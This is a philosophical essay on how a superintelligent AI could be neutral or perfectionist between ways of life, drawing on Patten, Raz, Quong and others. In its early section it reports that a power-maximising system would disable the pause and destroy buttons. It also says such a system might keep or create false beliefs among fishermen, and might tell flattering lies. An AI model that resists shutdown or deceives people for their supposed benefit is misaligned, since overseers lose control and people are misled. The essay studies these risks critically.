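| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

The system is right to avoid the menu of 100, but at the menu length it chooses, she ends up with something she didn't want almost half the time. The formula is the same whether she is choosing lunch or a husband. That error rate may be acceptable for lunch, but most people would probably prefer the menu of five when choosing a husband.

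The system would also sometimes ask a person to confirm an order, in case she gave it by mistake. In the toy model, she wants one of two things done and gets each step wrong 10% of the time. If her discount factor is 0.99, the system asks her to confirm once and then obeys. Her capability to get what she wants is then 0.96, compared with 0.89 if the system obeys at once and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks twice.

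Another proof shows that a perfectly rational person never loses power, and usually gains some, if the system commits in advance to doing what it would have done anyway, because she can then plan around its behaviour. This is Hayek's argument for fixed rules, derived here from a measure of what people can achieve.

The result about off switches is more troubling. In the toy model, a person has more power while the system is running, and the system can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive her of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if she would use it too often. In one numerical example, the system's help raises her power from 90 bits to 100, and it disables both buttons if she would press pause at more than about one in eleven opportunities. It would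 take the pause button away from the people who most wanted to use it. The system would be doing what its objective requires, so this would not be a failure of alignment.

Heitzig and Potham conjecture the rest without formal analysis. They expect the system to split resources equally between two people in most cases, for example if each person's power in bits rises in proportion to her resources. If extra resources became much more useful the more someone already had, the system might give everything to one person. The split also changes if people differ in how well they use resources. If each of the 200 units in the earlier example is worth half a bit to Ana and one bit to Ben, then with a ξ of 1 the system would arrive at almost exactly the equal-capability division, in which Ana gets about twice as much as Ben.

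They also expect the system to withhold the means of self-harm unless it believes the person most probably won't use them that way. So even though the objective sets no goals for Carla, the system might freeze her betting account at midnight to protect the options she would have next month.

The system might also mislead people about one another. Suppose fishermen keep to their quotas only because each believes his neighbours would report him, but none of them would. If learning the truth would lead them to empty the lake, leaving everyone with fewer options, the system would have a reason to maintain the false belief, or even to create it. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts. This would probably help, but it amounts to adding honesty as a separate value because the measure of power doesn't include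 it.

### Which goals should count for more?

This measure counts every possible goal equally. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others. Suppose a woman can attain ten goals that matter greatly to her, such as having children and practising her religion, and can also buy any of 1,000 washing powders. If she can attain each of these 1,010 goals with certainty, she has 9.98 bits of power. Losing the ten important ones would reduce her power by only about 0.014 bits.

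A goal could instead be a whole way of life, so that she doesn't have to choose between children and washing powder, but the measure would still count trivial choices as much as important ones. If a way of life combined one of ten careers with one of 1,000 powders, she would have 10,000 goals, or 13.3 bits. Losing all choice of career would be serious, but it would lower her total by 3.3 bits, exactly as much as losing 900 of the powders. The system could take away her choice of career and make up for it by offering her ten times as many powders.

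The obvious solution is to give important goals more weight, which requires someone to decide which goals are important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains why this is an old dispute. The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued that every claim about freedom is a claim that some agent is free from certain constraints to do or become certain things. Self-described defenders of negative liberty tend to include anything the agent might want to do, while defenders of positive liberty tend to include only what is rational, authentic or virtuous. A designer who weights all goals equally takes the extreme negative position, in which goals involving washing powders count as much as goals involving children. Any other weighting relies on some view of what makes a life good, and if that view is the designer's, the system begins to rank ways of life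 as a perfectionist would.

A designer might hope to avoid this by weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a possible extension, with the system gradually learning people's actual goals. Foster's survey shows that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely to be a person's own, the value of a set of options can depend simply on how many there are, as with Pattanaik and Xu. But if her preferences are fixed and known, only her favourite option matters.

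A superintelligence would be much closer to the second case. If it knew the nurse would stay in nursing, it would have no reason to keep a place open for her at art school. Most people would still think she was less free without the place, even if she never took it. Weighting by likelihood also favours common goals until the system learns what the individual wants. Few people want to be monks, so a system that went by the average would do little for Ben, though the monastery matters as much to him as a career does to anyone else.

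People could instead set their own weights. *Freedom Is All We Need*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests that each person divide 100 points among her values and regularly report how free she feels. A superintelligence would then maximise the total of these reports. Like Dworkin's clamshells, the points give everyone an equal say without requiring anyone to judge which values are best. This seems better than having the designer choose the weights, but the target is still a feeling. The proposal's author admits that it might be easier for a system to change how free people feel, with drugs or persuasion, than how free they are. Requiring the system to answer questions truthfully would make secret drugging harder, but it wouldn't help Dina, who might sincerely report feeling perfectly free in a settlement that she doesn't know how to leave.

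Using people's points without the reports would avoid that problem. But a system that maximised the weighted total could still raise it by teaching people to value whatever was easiest to provide. For example, if it could persuade Ben to care about washing powder, it would need to find fewer quiet valleys.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a more modest use of these measures, as a limit. The system could pursue other aims as long as it did not let long-term human power fall. It would then have no reason to keep adding options, but it could still replace career options with a choice of washing powders, because the total would stay the same. Separate minimums for basic capabilities, like Nussbaum's thresholds, would prevent such swaps without anyone having to weigh careers against washing powders.

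## Choosing a standard of neutrality

After guaranteeing those minimums, the system would still have a great deal left to distribute among different ways of life. Suppose it funds virtual entertainment and monasteries on equal terms, and the entertainment is so good that Ben's order has no recruits within a generation, though nobody forced anyone to leave. Whether the system was neutral depends on whether neutrality concerns its reasons, its aims, its policies or their results.

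### Four standards

In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Alan Patten describes government as a sequence in which a state has intentions, it adopts a policy, and the policy has effects. Most philosophers had applied neutrality to the intentions or the effects, but Patten applies it to the policy itself. Intentions can mean either the aim of a policy or the reason behind it, so there are four possible standards, which apply neutrality to the aim, the reason, the policy, or the effects.

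| Standard | The system breaches it if | Equal funding for games and monasteries |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of justification | Its basic reason for a policy is a judgement about the worth of a way of life | Neutral if it pays for both because people want them, but not if it pays because it considers both worthy |
| Neutrality of aim | It adopts a policy in order to make a way of life more or less successful | Neutral if it wasn't trying to attract people to either |
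| Neutrality of effect | Its policy makes one way of life more or less successful, and it does nothing to offset this | Not neutral, because the games flourished and the order died out |
| Neutrality of treatment | Its policies accommodate some ways of life more than others | Neutral if the support really was equal |

A policy can have a neutral justification without a neutral aim. If the system promoted games to reduce rioting, it wouldn't be judging the worth of games, but it would be trying to get more people to play them. Patten gives a similar example of legislators who establish the majority's church because this makes the state look more legitimate, though they don't know whether the church's teachings are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter rule that would forbid this. Under it, a state may not appeal to disputed views of the good or promote one of them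 as a means to something else.

A policy can also be unfair to a way of life without any such reason or aim. Patten imagines a public authority that puts a special tax on lacrosse only because fans will pay it without giving up the game. The authority doesn't look down on lacrosse, but the fans can reasonably ask why their hobby should make them pay more than others for public schools. Neutrality of treatment explains what is wrong with the tax.

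Equal treatment can still have very unequal effects. In another of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get to play and the cricketers can never raise a team. Patten thinks the authority has been neutral. Ben's order is in much the same position as the cricketers.

Patten describes three ways for a state to treat ways of life alike. It can leave them alone and let people spend their own incomes. It can provide services that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire brigade that protects both synagogues and squash clubs. Or it can support each activity in its own way, as when a town builds a swimming pool and a skateboard park. Paying for games and monasteries is an example of the third method, which is the hardest to apply because somebody has to decide when two different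 kinds of support are equal.

In *Against hands-on neutrality*, De Vries (2020) distinguishes giving people equal resources per head from giving them whatever would help them equally to live as they wish. The difference is large when a way of life has high fixed costs. Suppose each person can direct $20,000 a year to a way of life. Ben's monastery has 60 monks and costs $600,000 a year to maintain, which leaves each monk $10,000 to live on. A virtual world with 10 million players costs $600 million a year to run, which leaves each player $19,940. If half the members of each leave, the remaining players have $19,880 each and the remaining monks have nothing. The system would have to pay each of the 30 monks $30,000 to leave them with $10,000 each, or $610,000 if only one monk remained.

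De Vries rejects both versions because they would make people who dislike all sport pay for tennis courts once the town had built football pitches. Abundance would weaken this objection. De Vries also notes that theories of this kind compensate people only within a single area of life, so a skateboard park gives squash players a claim to compensation but gives churches none. A superintelligence would therefore have to decide whether games and monasteries are rivals. They seem to be, because they compete for the same years of a young person's life.

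Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. It matters most for commitments such as religion, sexuality and family, which people often can't give up without feeling they have betrayed something. The system would therefore need a much stronger reason to neglect a monastery than to neglect a cricket pitch.

### Keeping ways of life at a fixed strength

Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that he thought it impossible to achieve and futile to pursue, because educational institutions inevitably make the social climate favour some ways of life. He also doubted that anyone could establish how deep such effects went. A superintelligence might remove these practical obstacles by estimating how many novices the order had lost to each new game and then making up for the loss.

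However good its measurements were, the system would still have to choose what to compare the order's current strength with. It could use the order's strength last year, in a world without the system, or in a world where every way of life had equal funds, and each comparison would call for a different correction. The system would also have to decide what counts as one way of life. The disappearance of Ben's order is a total loss if the order is the unit, but growth in another order might make up for it if the unit is Catholicism. Even basic liberties breach neutrality of effect. As Patten points out, boring and unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them, and liberals don't think they owe anyone compensation for that.

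A way of life can succeed by having many followers or by being easy to follow. Keeping the number of followers fixed would be steering, for the same reason that setting housing rules to keep the population steady would be. If the system decided that the order should always have 60 monks and young people lost interest, it would have to make the monastery more attractive or the games duller until enough of them joined. According to De Vries, Denise Réaume suggests a milder version of this, in which a local government might owe cricket fans a "Cricket Appreciation Day" or an exhibition match to attract players. A superintelligence that knew which exhibition would convert which spectator could use such events to recruit players without fail.

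The system could instead keep the monk's life possible. It could promise support to anyone who wanted that life, however few others did, and pay the $610,000 for the last monk. After his death, it could maintain the buildings and preserve the chants so that a later generation could start again. This would set a target for what is available to people, not for how they live. The promise would not give Ben any brothers to sing with. Rawls accepted losses of this kind because he believed no society has room for every valuable way of life. A designer could sensibly require neutrality of justification, aim and treatment, and add this promise in place of neutrality of effect.

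### Neutrality in the system's answers

The system would also need a standard for its conversations, since Ben might ask whether he should join the order. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no AI can be completely neutral about politics, because the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position, doing nothing favours the stronger side, and neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. They also give technical reasons, such as that training data carry the biases of the people who wrote and selected them. A superintelligence might overcome the technical problems but not the others.

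They nevertheless think AI systems can approximate neutrality, and propose eight techniques. Some apply to single answers, others to a whole system or to all the AI systems in use. They had political opinions in mind, but the techniques also suit questions about how to live. The table applies them to Ben's question.

| Level | Technique | What Ben gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | No answer | It doesn't help him |
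| Single answer | Avoidance | The order's daily timetable | It may frustrate him, and the choice of fact may hint at an opinion |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The case for joining and the case against, from every reasonable point of view | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Single answer | Output transparency | An opinion with a note about its bias | It may still sway him |
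| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The answer anyone else would get | It ignores his circumstances |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | An answer that shares his outlook | It confirms what he already believes |
| Whole system | System transparency | A public account of the system's biases | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Different answers from different systems | It may confuse him, and it requires several independent systems |

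Fisher and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without acknowledging it in about 21% of its answers. Both models are now long out of date, but the difference between them suggests that neutrality depends partly on how developers build a system.

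Transparency would be weak protection against a superintelligence, because there is evidence that biased models influence even people who know about the bias. Diversity would be impossible if one system ran all the advisers. Reasonable pluralism seems the best of the eight for Ben, provided the system also tells him the facts plainly, such as how many novices leave in their first year. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be fully achievable for anyone who accepts the values behind it.

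### If the system knew better

These standards explain how to be neutral, but not why a system should be neutral if it knows that one way of life is better than another. In that case, some of the best-known arguments for neutrality would be stronger than others.

One argument for neutrality is that governments make mistakes. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people who silence an opinion assume their own infallibility, and that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly. A superintelligence weakens this argument more than any of the others, because it would make far fewer mistakes. Some doubt would remain, because, as Gabriel writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, any existing moral theory is very unlikely to contain the whole truth, since each of the main Western ones has implausible implications or leaves too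 much undecided. But this argument would get weaker as the system learned more.

Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka argued that an activity improves a person's life only if she endorses it. On this view, making a gamer kneel in chapel does him no good if he thinks prayer is pointless, even if a superintelligence correctly judges that prayer is worthwhile. Its better knowledge therefore doesn't weaken the argument. Some perfectionists reply that people forced into piano lessons may later be grateful. Dworkin answered that later approval doesn't count if the method that produced it made the person less able to judge for herself. That condition would be essential for a superintelligence, which could probably get people to approve of almost anything. The argument supports neutrality only in part, because a superintelligence could give monasteries more money than games, and argue honestly for prayer,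 without making anyone live a life they reject.

A third argument appeals to respect. Charles Larmore holds that persons are distinguished by their ability to think and act on reasons, and that respecting them requires political principles to be as justifiable to them as to us. Where people disagree about the good, this means arguing from common ground. Rawls's view that political power needs reasons citizens can share leads to a similar conclusion. Jonathan Quong adds that a state that encourages some ways of life over others presumes that some citizens can't fully manage their own lives. The argument applies even if the state is right about the good, just as a monk who is right about how to live would still owe the gamer a justification she can accept.

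In one of the two senses of respect that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes here, the state need only respect people's ability to revise their views and give them sound reasons for what it does. A superintelligence that openly favoured monasteries could do this better than any government, since it could answer each person's objections.

Alternatively, respect may require the state to respect the views people already hold, if they reached them reasonably and those views are part of who they are. How many views this protects depends on what "reasonably" means. If a view has to withstand new information and critical reflection, few might survive conversations with a superintelligence. If any sincere search for meaning is enough, even belief in astrology qualifies, but it is then less clear that the state is respecting people's ability to reason.

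The argument from respect therefore holds even if the system knows better than people do, but perhaps not if the system also convinces everyone by honest argument. Until it has convinced everyone, it would owe people reasons they could accept.

### Fair principles and civil peace

Gabriel draws a similar conclusion about AI in general. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found the truth would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so an AI based on it would impose values on those who disagreed, which Gabriel warns could lead to domination. A superintelligence might be more persuasive than he allows, but it could still persuade people before acting on its view.

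One way to find fair principles is to look for ones that different traditions already accept for their own reasons, such as human rights. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue, while rights to goods and services give more guidance but have less support. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But interpretations of these principles differed between documents, and people from regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in writing the documents. Human rights would protect Ben's freedom to become a monk but would not settle how much money his monastery should get.

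The last argument is that neutrality keeps the peace. Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes how supporters of neutrality see it as an extension of religious tolerance, which European states adopted partly because they were tired of fighting over religion. A superintelligence could probably prevent such wars whichever way of life it favoured, so the argument would be much weaker once the system was running.

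The argument that neutrality keeps the peace is much stronger before the superintelligence is built. If people expected the system to promote one way of life, every group would have a reason to seize control of it or to stop others from building it. Hanson warns that many people would regard an imposed set of values as an act of war. A credible promise of neutrality would give them less to fight over. But the philosopher George Sher argues that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable cooperation, and countries such as Denmark have long been peaceful with an established church.

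### Whether neutrality is itself a liberal commitment

Critics have often objected that supposedly neutral standards favor some ways of life over others. Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that the imagined choice from which Rawls derived his principles presupposes an individualistic view, on which the best thing for a person is to pursue her own path without interference. People who find meaning in obedience to an abbot or in the customs of a village might see a neutral system as propaganda for a different way of life.

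Will Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguishes three versions of the charge that liberal states favour individualistic ways of life, and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. He says that a neutral state leaves people free to pursue common aims outside politics. Monks, for example, need one another to pursue their way of life, but they do not need the government to declare it the best. This argument is less convincing as an answer to people who want their whole society to share a faith.

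Patten accepts that neutrality rests on a value that is not neutral, which he calls fair opportunity for self-determination. This means a fair chance to pursue the conception of the good that one actually has. He compares this to a country that stays neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep Sweden's friendship. The country is still neutral in that quarrel, even though its reason is partisan.

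On this view, the system owes no neutrality to ways of life that would deny self-determination to others. Patten argues that anyone who demanded neutral treatment for such a way of life would contradict himself by claiming an opportunity he wanted to take away from others. But the elders of Dina's settlement need not demand neutral treatment. They could say that God requires obedience, without appealing to self-determination. Patten's reply shows that neutrality is coherent, but not that everyone has reason to accept it. A neutral superintelligence would still apply a disputed liberal value to the whole world, and its designers ought to admit this.

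### Arneson's case against neutrality

Arneson, in *Description of Research*, rejects the idea that a society could be just regardless of whether its members are leading genuinely good lives. He argues that if we knew an opportunity would do nobody any good, we would no longer have to provide it. Governments rarely know this, but a superintelligence might. Arneson's argument implies that a superintelligence could stop maintaining the empty monastery if it foresaw that nobody would ever return to it or benefit from its being there.

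Arneson also denies that it is disrespectful to act on a justified belief that someone is incompetent in some respect. This seriously challenges Quong's argument, because a superintelligence's beliefs about people's abilities would usually be justified. It could know that Carla handles money badly without thinking less of her as a person. But a superintelligence would be more competent than everyone at nearly everything, so if greater competence were enough to justify steering, it could steer anyone in almost any decision.

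Abundance strengthens another of Arneson's arguments. Patten reports that Arneson imagines a state using a windfall to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers, so nobody seems to have a complaint.

Patten replies that fans of musicals might still have a complaint. If the subsidy attracted some of them to opera, the remaining fans could face higher prices and worse shows. More generally, attempts to improve people's way of life work on only some of them. Those who don't change are left with a way of life that has become harder to follow and perhaps less rewarding. Patten thinks this is unfair to them even if the state is right about which way of life is better, though he accepts that a large enough benefit could sometimes outweigh the unfairness.

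This reply assumes that some people will not respond. Patten says it would take "a small miracle" for everyone to do so, but a superintelligence might achieve it. If it drew every gamer into a monastery and they all came to love the life, nobody would be left worse off and the unfairness would disappear. Anyone who still objected would have to argue that people lose something when they no longer direct their own lives, even if their new lives are better.

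## Testing neutrality against perfectionist objections

A neutral superintelligence would not favour monasteries over games even if it knew that monks lead better lives. Perfectionists think this would be a mistake. Few of them want to force anyone to pray, and most would be content with public support for worthwhile activities, so a designer can't dismiss their objection by arguing that compulsion is wrong.

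### Raz on worthwhile options

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1939–2022) built his perfectionism around freedom. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that people in modern societies live well partly by being authors of their own lives. In an interview with Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong lists three things a person needs for this on Raz's view: the ability to understand her choices, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation by others.

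Raz illustrated the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. He has enough food and can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but none of these choices lets him shape his life. A superintelligence that offered people a thousand brands of washing powder but no choice of career would leave them in much the same position.

Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A man who torments his neighbour doesn't live any better because he chose to do so freely. A state that protects bad options therefore doesn't promote anyone's valuable autonomy.

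Good options depend on what Raz called social forms, the shared practices that make an activity possible. Nobody can be a barrister without courts, or marry in a society that has no idea of marriage. An income would not give Ben a contemplative life if everyone had forgotten how to run a religious order. Raz warned that strict neutrality would put many cherished parts of a culture at risk. If he was right, a system that provides resources must also sustain practices and decide which ones deserve support.

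Kymlicka accepted that people need a range of options, but thought that judging ways of life was a task for civil society, not the state. By civil society he meant the places where people argue and associate freely, such as churches, clubs and the press. He suggested that a state could give people tax credits for supporting whatever cultural activities they thought worthwhile, so that it would pay for variety without ranking the options.

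A superintelligence could run such a scheme easily, but it would do little for practices with high fixed costs and few supporters, such as Ben's order. It would also fail if everyone asked the same system which activities deserved their credits, because the spending would then follow a single ranking.

### Whether subsidies manipulate people

Quong argues that the subsidies Raz defends are manipulative, and so conflict with Raz's own account of freedom. Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that Quong borrows his account of manipulation from Nozick. A manipulator deliberately changes someone's options to get her to choose what she otherwise wouldn't have, and she would have preferred the options she had before. A state that taxes people to subsidise opera leaves them with less money and cheaper opera. Most of them would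 rather have kept the money, since they could have spent it on opera if they had wanted to.

This objection would still apply under abundance. Even if machines produced everything and nobody paid tax, people could complain that the system spent $100 per person on opera instead of giving them the cash.

Raz's defenders answer that Quong starts from the wrong baseline. In Raz's view, everyone has a duty to help provide everyone else with the conditions of autonomy, including an adequate range of options, so taxpayers were never entitled to keep part of the money. But this reply works only if good options would disappear without support, and Quong doubts that they would once everyone had a fair share of resources.

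Theatres could disappear even if everybody chose sensibly. Suppose a theatre in a town of 10,000 people costs $200,000 a year to run. A thousand regulars would pay up to $150 each for a season ticket, which would bring in $150,000. The other 9,000 people never go, but each would pay $10 a year to keep the theatre open in case they or their children want it one day. The theatre is worth $240,000 to the town, but it closes because ticket sales can't cover its costs.

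If the system collected $8 from everyone and sold season tickets for $120, the theatre would break even. The regulars would each pay $128 for something worth $150 to them, and the others would each pay $8 for something worth $10. Everyone would prefer this to keeping their $8 and losing the theatre, so on Nozick's account the subsidy manipulates nobody. A cash grant would not help, because no single person's $10 affects whether the theatre survives.

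Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it whether or not they have paid. Billingham suggests that a wide range of worthwhile options is a public good. When individual choices narrow the range, nobody has an incentive to widen it again.

This is a good defence of subsidies, but it doesn't establish as much as perfectionists want. The system saved the theatre because of what people would pay, without judging whether drama improves anyone's life, so a neutral system could have done the same. Raz's argument supports more than neutrality allows only when people would let a valuable practice die even after considering what they and their children might want from it. The system then has to rely on its own judgement that the practice is worth saving.

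### Whether subsidies are paternalistic

Quong also charges that such a judgement is usually paternalistic. He uses the word more broadly than Gerald Dworkin does. For Quong, an act is paternalistic if it aims to benefit someone and rests partly on a negative judgement about her ability to decide well for herself, even if it doesn't restrict her freedom. In one of his examples, a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a conference paper, because she expects him to watch football otherwise. If people with fair shares of resources still need a subsidy to get them into museums, the state is most likely offering it because it thinks they would choose badly.

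The philosopher Matthew Kramer replied that a subsidy is no more insulting than a shopkeeper's prices, since both respond to what people are inclined to do. But Billingham points out that the shopkeeper sets her prices for her own benefit, while the state claims to act for the museum visitor's good.

Kramer gives a better example, a free public festival meant to create fellowship among citizens. If the organisers charged for entry, people would come as customers, and some of the fellowship would be lost. The organisers can provide the festival without doubting anyone's judgement, because no one could buy this fellowship on their own.

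Quong thinks paternalism toward competent adults needs a strong justification, but he doesn't think it is always wrong. Others think some paternalism needs no special justification. Chris Mills argues that if people deserve respect for their capacity for autonomy, measures that protect this capacity don't disrespect them. On this view, a rule that let Carla lock her betting account would be easy to defend, and perhaps a rule that locked it for her would be too. Quong objects that many reasonable people don't give autonomy so much weight. But his objection assumes that political principles must be acceptable to all reasonable people, which Raz and Mills dispute.

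A superintelligence's negative judgements about people would usually be accurate, so Quong can't object that they are unfair. His objection has to be that people are entitled to run their own lives even when they run them badly. That objection applies to a subsidy meant to correct people's choices, but not to one that provides something people want and can't buy individually.

### If the system knows and says nothing

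Thomas Hurka, George Sher and Steven Wall offer arguments for perfectionism that depend less on autonomy. For Hurka, a good life develops the capacities central to human nature, such as reason, and people should care about developing others' capacities as well as their own. Suppose a woman spends twelve hours a day on a puzzle game, and a superintelligence can tell, at almost no expense, that she would flourish as a botanist. A friend who knew this and never mentioned it would owe her an explanation. A government could explain its silence by saying that it doesn't know what would be good for her or that finding out would be too expensive, but the superintelligence could give neither reason.

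Sher adds that governments cannot avoid shaping what people want, because their roads, schools and taxes create incentives and influence tastes whatever officials intend. He argues that producing these effects deliberately takes no more autonomy from people than producing them unintentionally. Similarly, Wall writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a society which never promotes the good still accepts the environment its decisions produce, and that this environment may be full of pressures that make it hard to think clearly.

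Sher and Wall are right that the system would influence people whatever it did. But a superintelligence that influenced people deliberately could adjust to their responses, which a side effect doesn't do. If a new road happens to make botany less convenient, a determined botanist can take a longer route. A system trying to make her give up botany could close that route too, and keep adjusting until she stopped. The $250 gift has this problem, because the outcome stays the same whatever the person does. A published subsidy for botany avoids it, because the subsidy doesn't change in response to what people do.

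Ronald Dworkin gave another reason for caution. He accepted that everyone is influenced by other people's ideas about how to live, but he thought this influence should arise from millions of separate decisions rather than a majority's use of political power. A superintelligence would make this difficult because even its neutral rules would shape everyone's environment. A designer could come closer to Dworkin's ideal by letting the people involved make many of the decisions that shape a culture, such as what schools perform and what towns celebrate.

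### Respect and authority

Nussbaum (2011) replies to perfectionists that respect for people extends to the doctrines they already hold, even astrology. She argues that these doctrines are so much a part of people's search for meaning that when a government publicly denigrates them, it suggests that the people who hold them are worth less than other citizens.

Nussbaum's worry becomes more serious if the critic is a superintelligence. An astrologer who loses a vote can tell herself that the majority is wrong, but if a system that is almost never wrong announces that astrology is worthless, she and her neighbours will probably believe it. A public ranking of lives could destroy millions of people's conviction that their plans are worth carrying out, a conviction Rawls considered essential to self-respect.

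Wall replies that people have an interest in self-respect they have earned. It is better to lead a worthwhile life than merely to be sure that one does. This is a good reason not to deceive the astrologer if she asks, but a weaker reason for an official ranking, which would humiliate many people who had no better life within reach. The system could fund astronomy without publishing a verdict on astrologers, although some of them would no doubt infer one from the funding.

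Under Raz's theory of authority, one person normally has authority over another if the second would follow the reasons that apply to her better by obeying than by deciding for herself. A superintelligence would seem to pass this test for almost every decision anyone makes. But Raz limited the scope of such authority by noting that people often have reason to make personal decisions for themselves, even if they make some of them badly.

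Quong thinks this limit is too weak, because getting a decision right will sometimes matter more than making it oneself. In one of his cases, a doctor takes charge at the scene of an accident, and the bystanders should obey her because they have a duty to help the victims and she knows how. In another, your aunt knows that you would be better off learning chess than watching old sitcoms, but you don't have to obey her because the choice concerns only your own life. Quong concludes that superior knowledge gives someone authority over other people only when it helps those people fulfil their duties of justice. On this view, a superintelligence could have authority over Carla's taxes but not over how she spends her evenings.

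Quong's cases show that knowing better doesn't entitle the system to command people, but they don't rule out advice. The aunt, for instance, may still recommend chess and pay for the lessons.

A system that promoted good lives would also need to decide whose life to improve first. Some perfectionists give more weight to gains by people who have already achieved more. By that rule, the system might help an excellent violinist become great before it taught a beginner to play. Others value equal gains equally, whether from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100. Hurka (2021) notes in *Perfectionism* that whether the theory supports liberty and equality depends largely on what it counts as good. If it counts self-direction as a good, for instance, it favours liberty. A designer can therefore make perfectionism safer by choosing the goods carefully, but people disagree about which goods to include.

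### Wanting what one has learned to want

Another objection is that people's existing aims may not deserve support. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has shaped it to fit her options. Sen warned against measuring how well off people are by how satisfied they feel, since people in lasting deprivation may learn to want very little.

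Suppose the nurse grew up in a town where girls became nurses or shop assistants, and at twelve she gave up the idea of painting. If the system funds whatever people want, it will build another nursing school in the town. The next generation of girls will grow up surrounded by nurses and want to be nurses too. Neutrality between people's existing aims would preserve an injustice without anyone intending it.

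People's choices don't always show what they value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe that a person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same from outside whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that choices often contradict people's stated values. For example, people say they want accurate information, but false stories spread faster online than true ones because people choose to share them. They conclude that AI should serve people's aspirations rather than the sum of their preferences, within firm limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

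Circumstances shape every preference, so that alone can't be a reason to discard one. Ben may love silence because he grew up in a noisy house, and monks learn to value obedience from other monks. Someone who finds the nurse's contentment suspicious but not the monk's needs a reason for treating them differently, and that reason may well be a view about which lives are good. The objection therefore helps perfectionists only if they can defend such a view on other grounds.

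A neutral system could respond by changing people's circumstances instead of judging their wants. It could let the town's children learn from art teachers as well as nurses, and offer the nurse a paid year at art school with a right to return to her job. If she still preferred nursing afterwards, we would have much less reason to doubt her preference. This approach suits Dina too. A system that provided only for existing demand would not take it, so neutrality has to cover the conditions in which people form their aims.

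The approach is slow and would come too late for some people. A woman of eighty who learned long ago not to want an education may turn down every course the system offers. Her loss is real, but a system that changed her wants directly would be shaping them from outside, as her upbringing did, and with far more power.

Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system that corrects people's preferences for their own good will discover that flattering lies often produce good outcomes. Overconfidence keeps people training for marathons, and exaggerated faith in a treatment makes patients more likely to follow it. The system might tell the nurse that she has a rare gift so that she finally tries painting. Kazeev and Phan would forbid such lies outright, whatever their benefits. The system could still choose what to emphasize and when to speak, as a tactful doctor does.

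### Chan's moderate perfectionism

The objections so far seem to require a theory of the good life. The political philosopher Joseph Chan argued in 2000 that perfectionists can do without one. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, explains that Chan relies on separate judgements about particular goods. These include "agency goods", which are personal qualities such as courage and practical wisdom, and "prudential goods", such as friendship and the experience of beauty. A state can support friendship and art without deciding whether a life centred on friendship is better than one centred on art. It can also recognise that some lives lack nearly all of these goods, as a life of addiction to hard drugs usually does.

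Mang makes these judgements more modest still by claiming only that relationships are good, and addiction bad, for "most, if not all" people. A few hermits may be better off without close relationships, and a few novelists may write their best work on hard drugs. A superintelligence could probably identify these exceptions, but only by making forecasts about individuals. Mang's simpler solution is for the state to promote many different goods by mild means, so that people can ignore the ones that don't suit them. Ben could skip the subsidised sociable evenings, as long as the system also looked after quiet places.

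Gaus held that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Smokers and non-smokers may agree that health is good and still disagree about how much pleasure it is worth giving up, so policies against smoking fail this test. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that judgements like "health is good" settle policy, because setting a budget requires weighing goods against one another. But the same test would also count against most laws about justice.

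Wall asks why perfectionists should limit themselves to separate judgements about the good life, since a complete doctrine could include respect for people who reject it and so need not be intolerant. In *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*, Mang replies that citizens could not be expected to agree on the whole doctrine, and that it is unclear how officials could present only its popular parts. He also insists that judgements should be sound as well as widely accepted, since racist beliefs have sometimes been popular.

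Mang warns against working out a complete theory of the good, choosing policies by that theory, and defending them in public with uncontroversial remarks about friendship. A superintelligence might do this, so a designer should require the judgements it publishes to be the ones that actually determine its policies.

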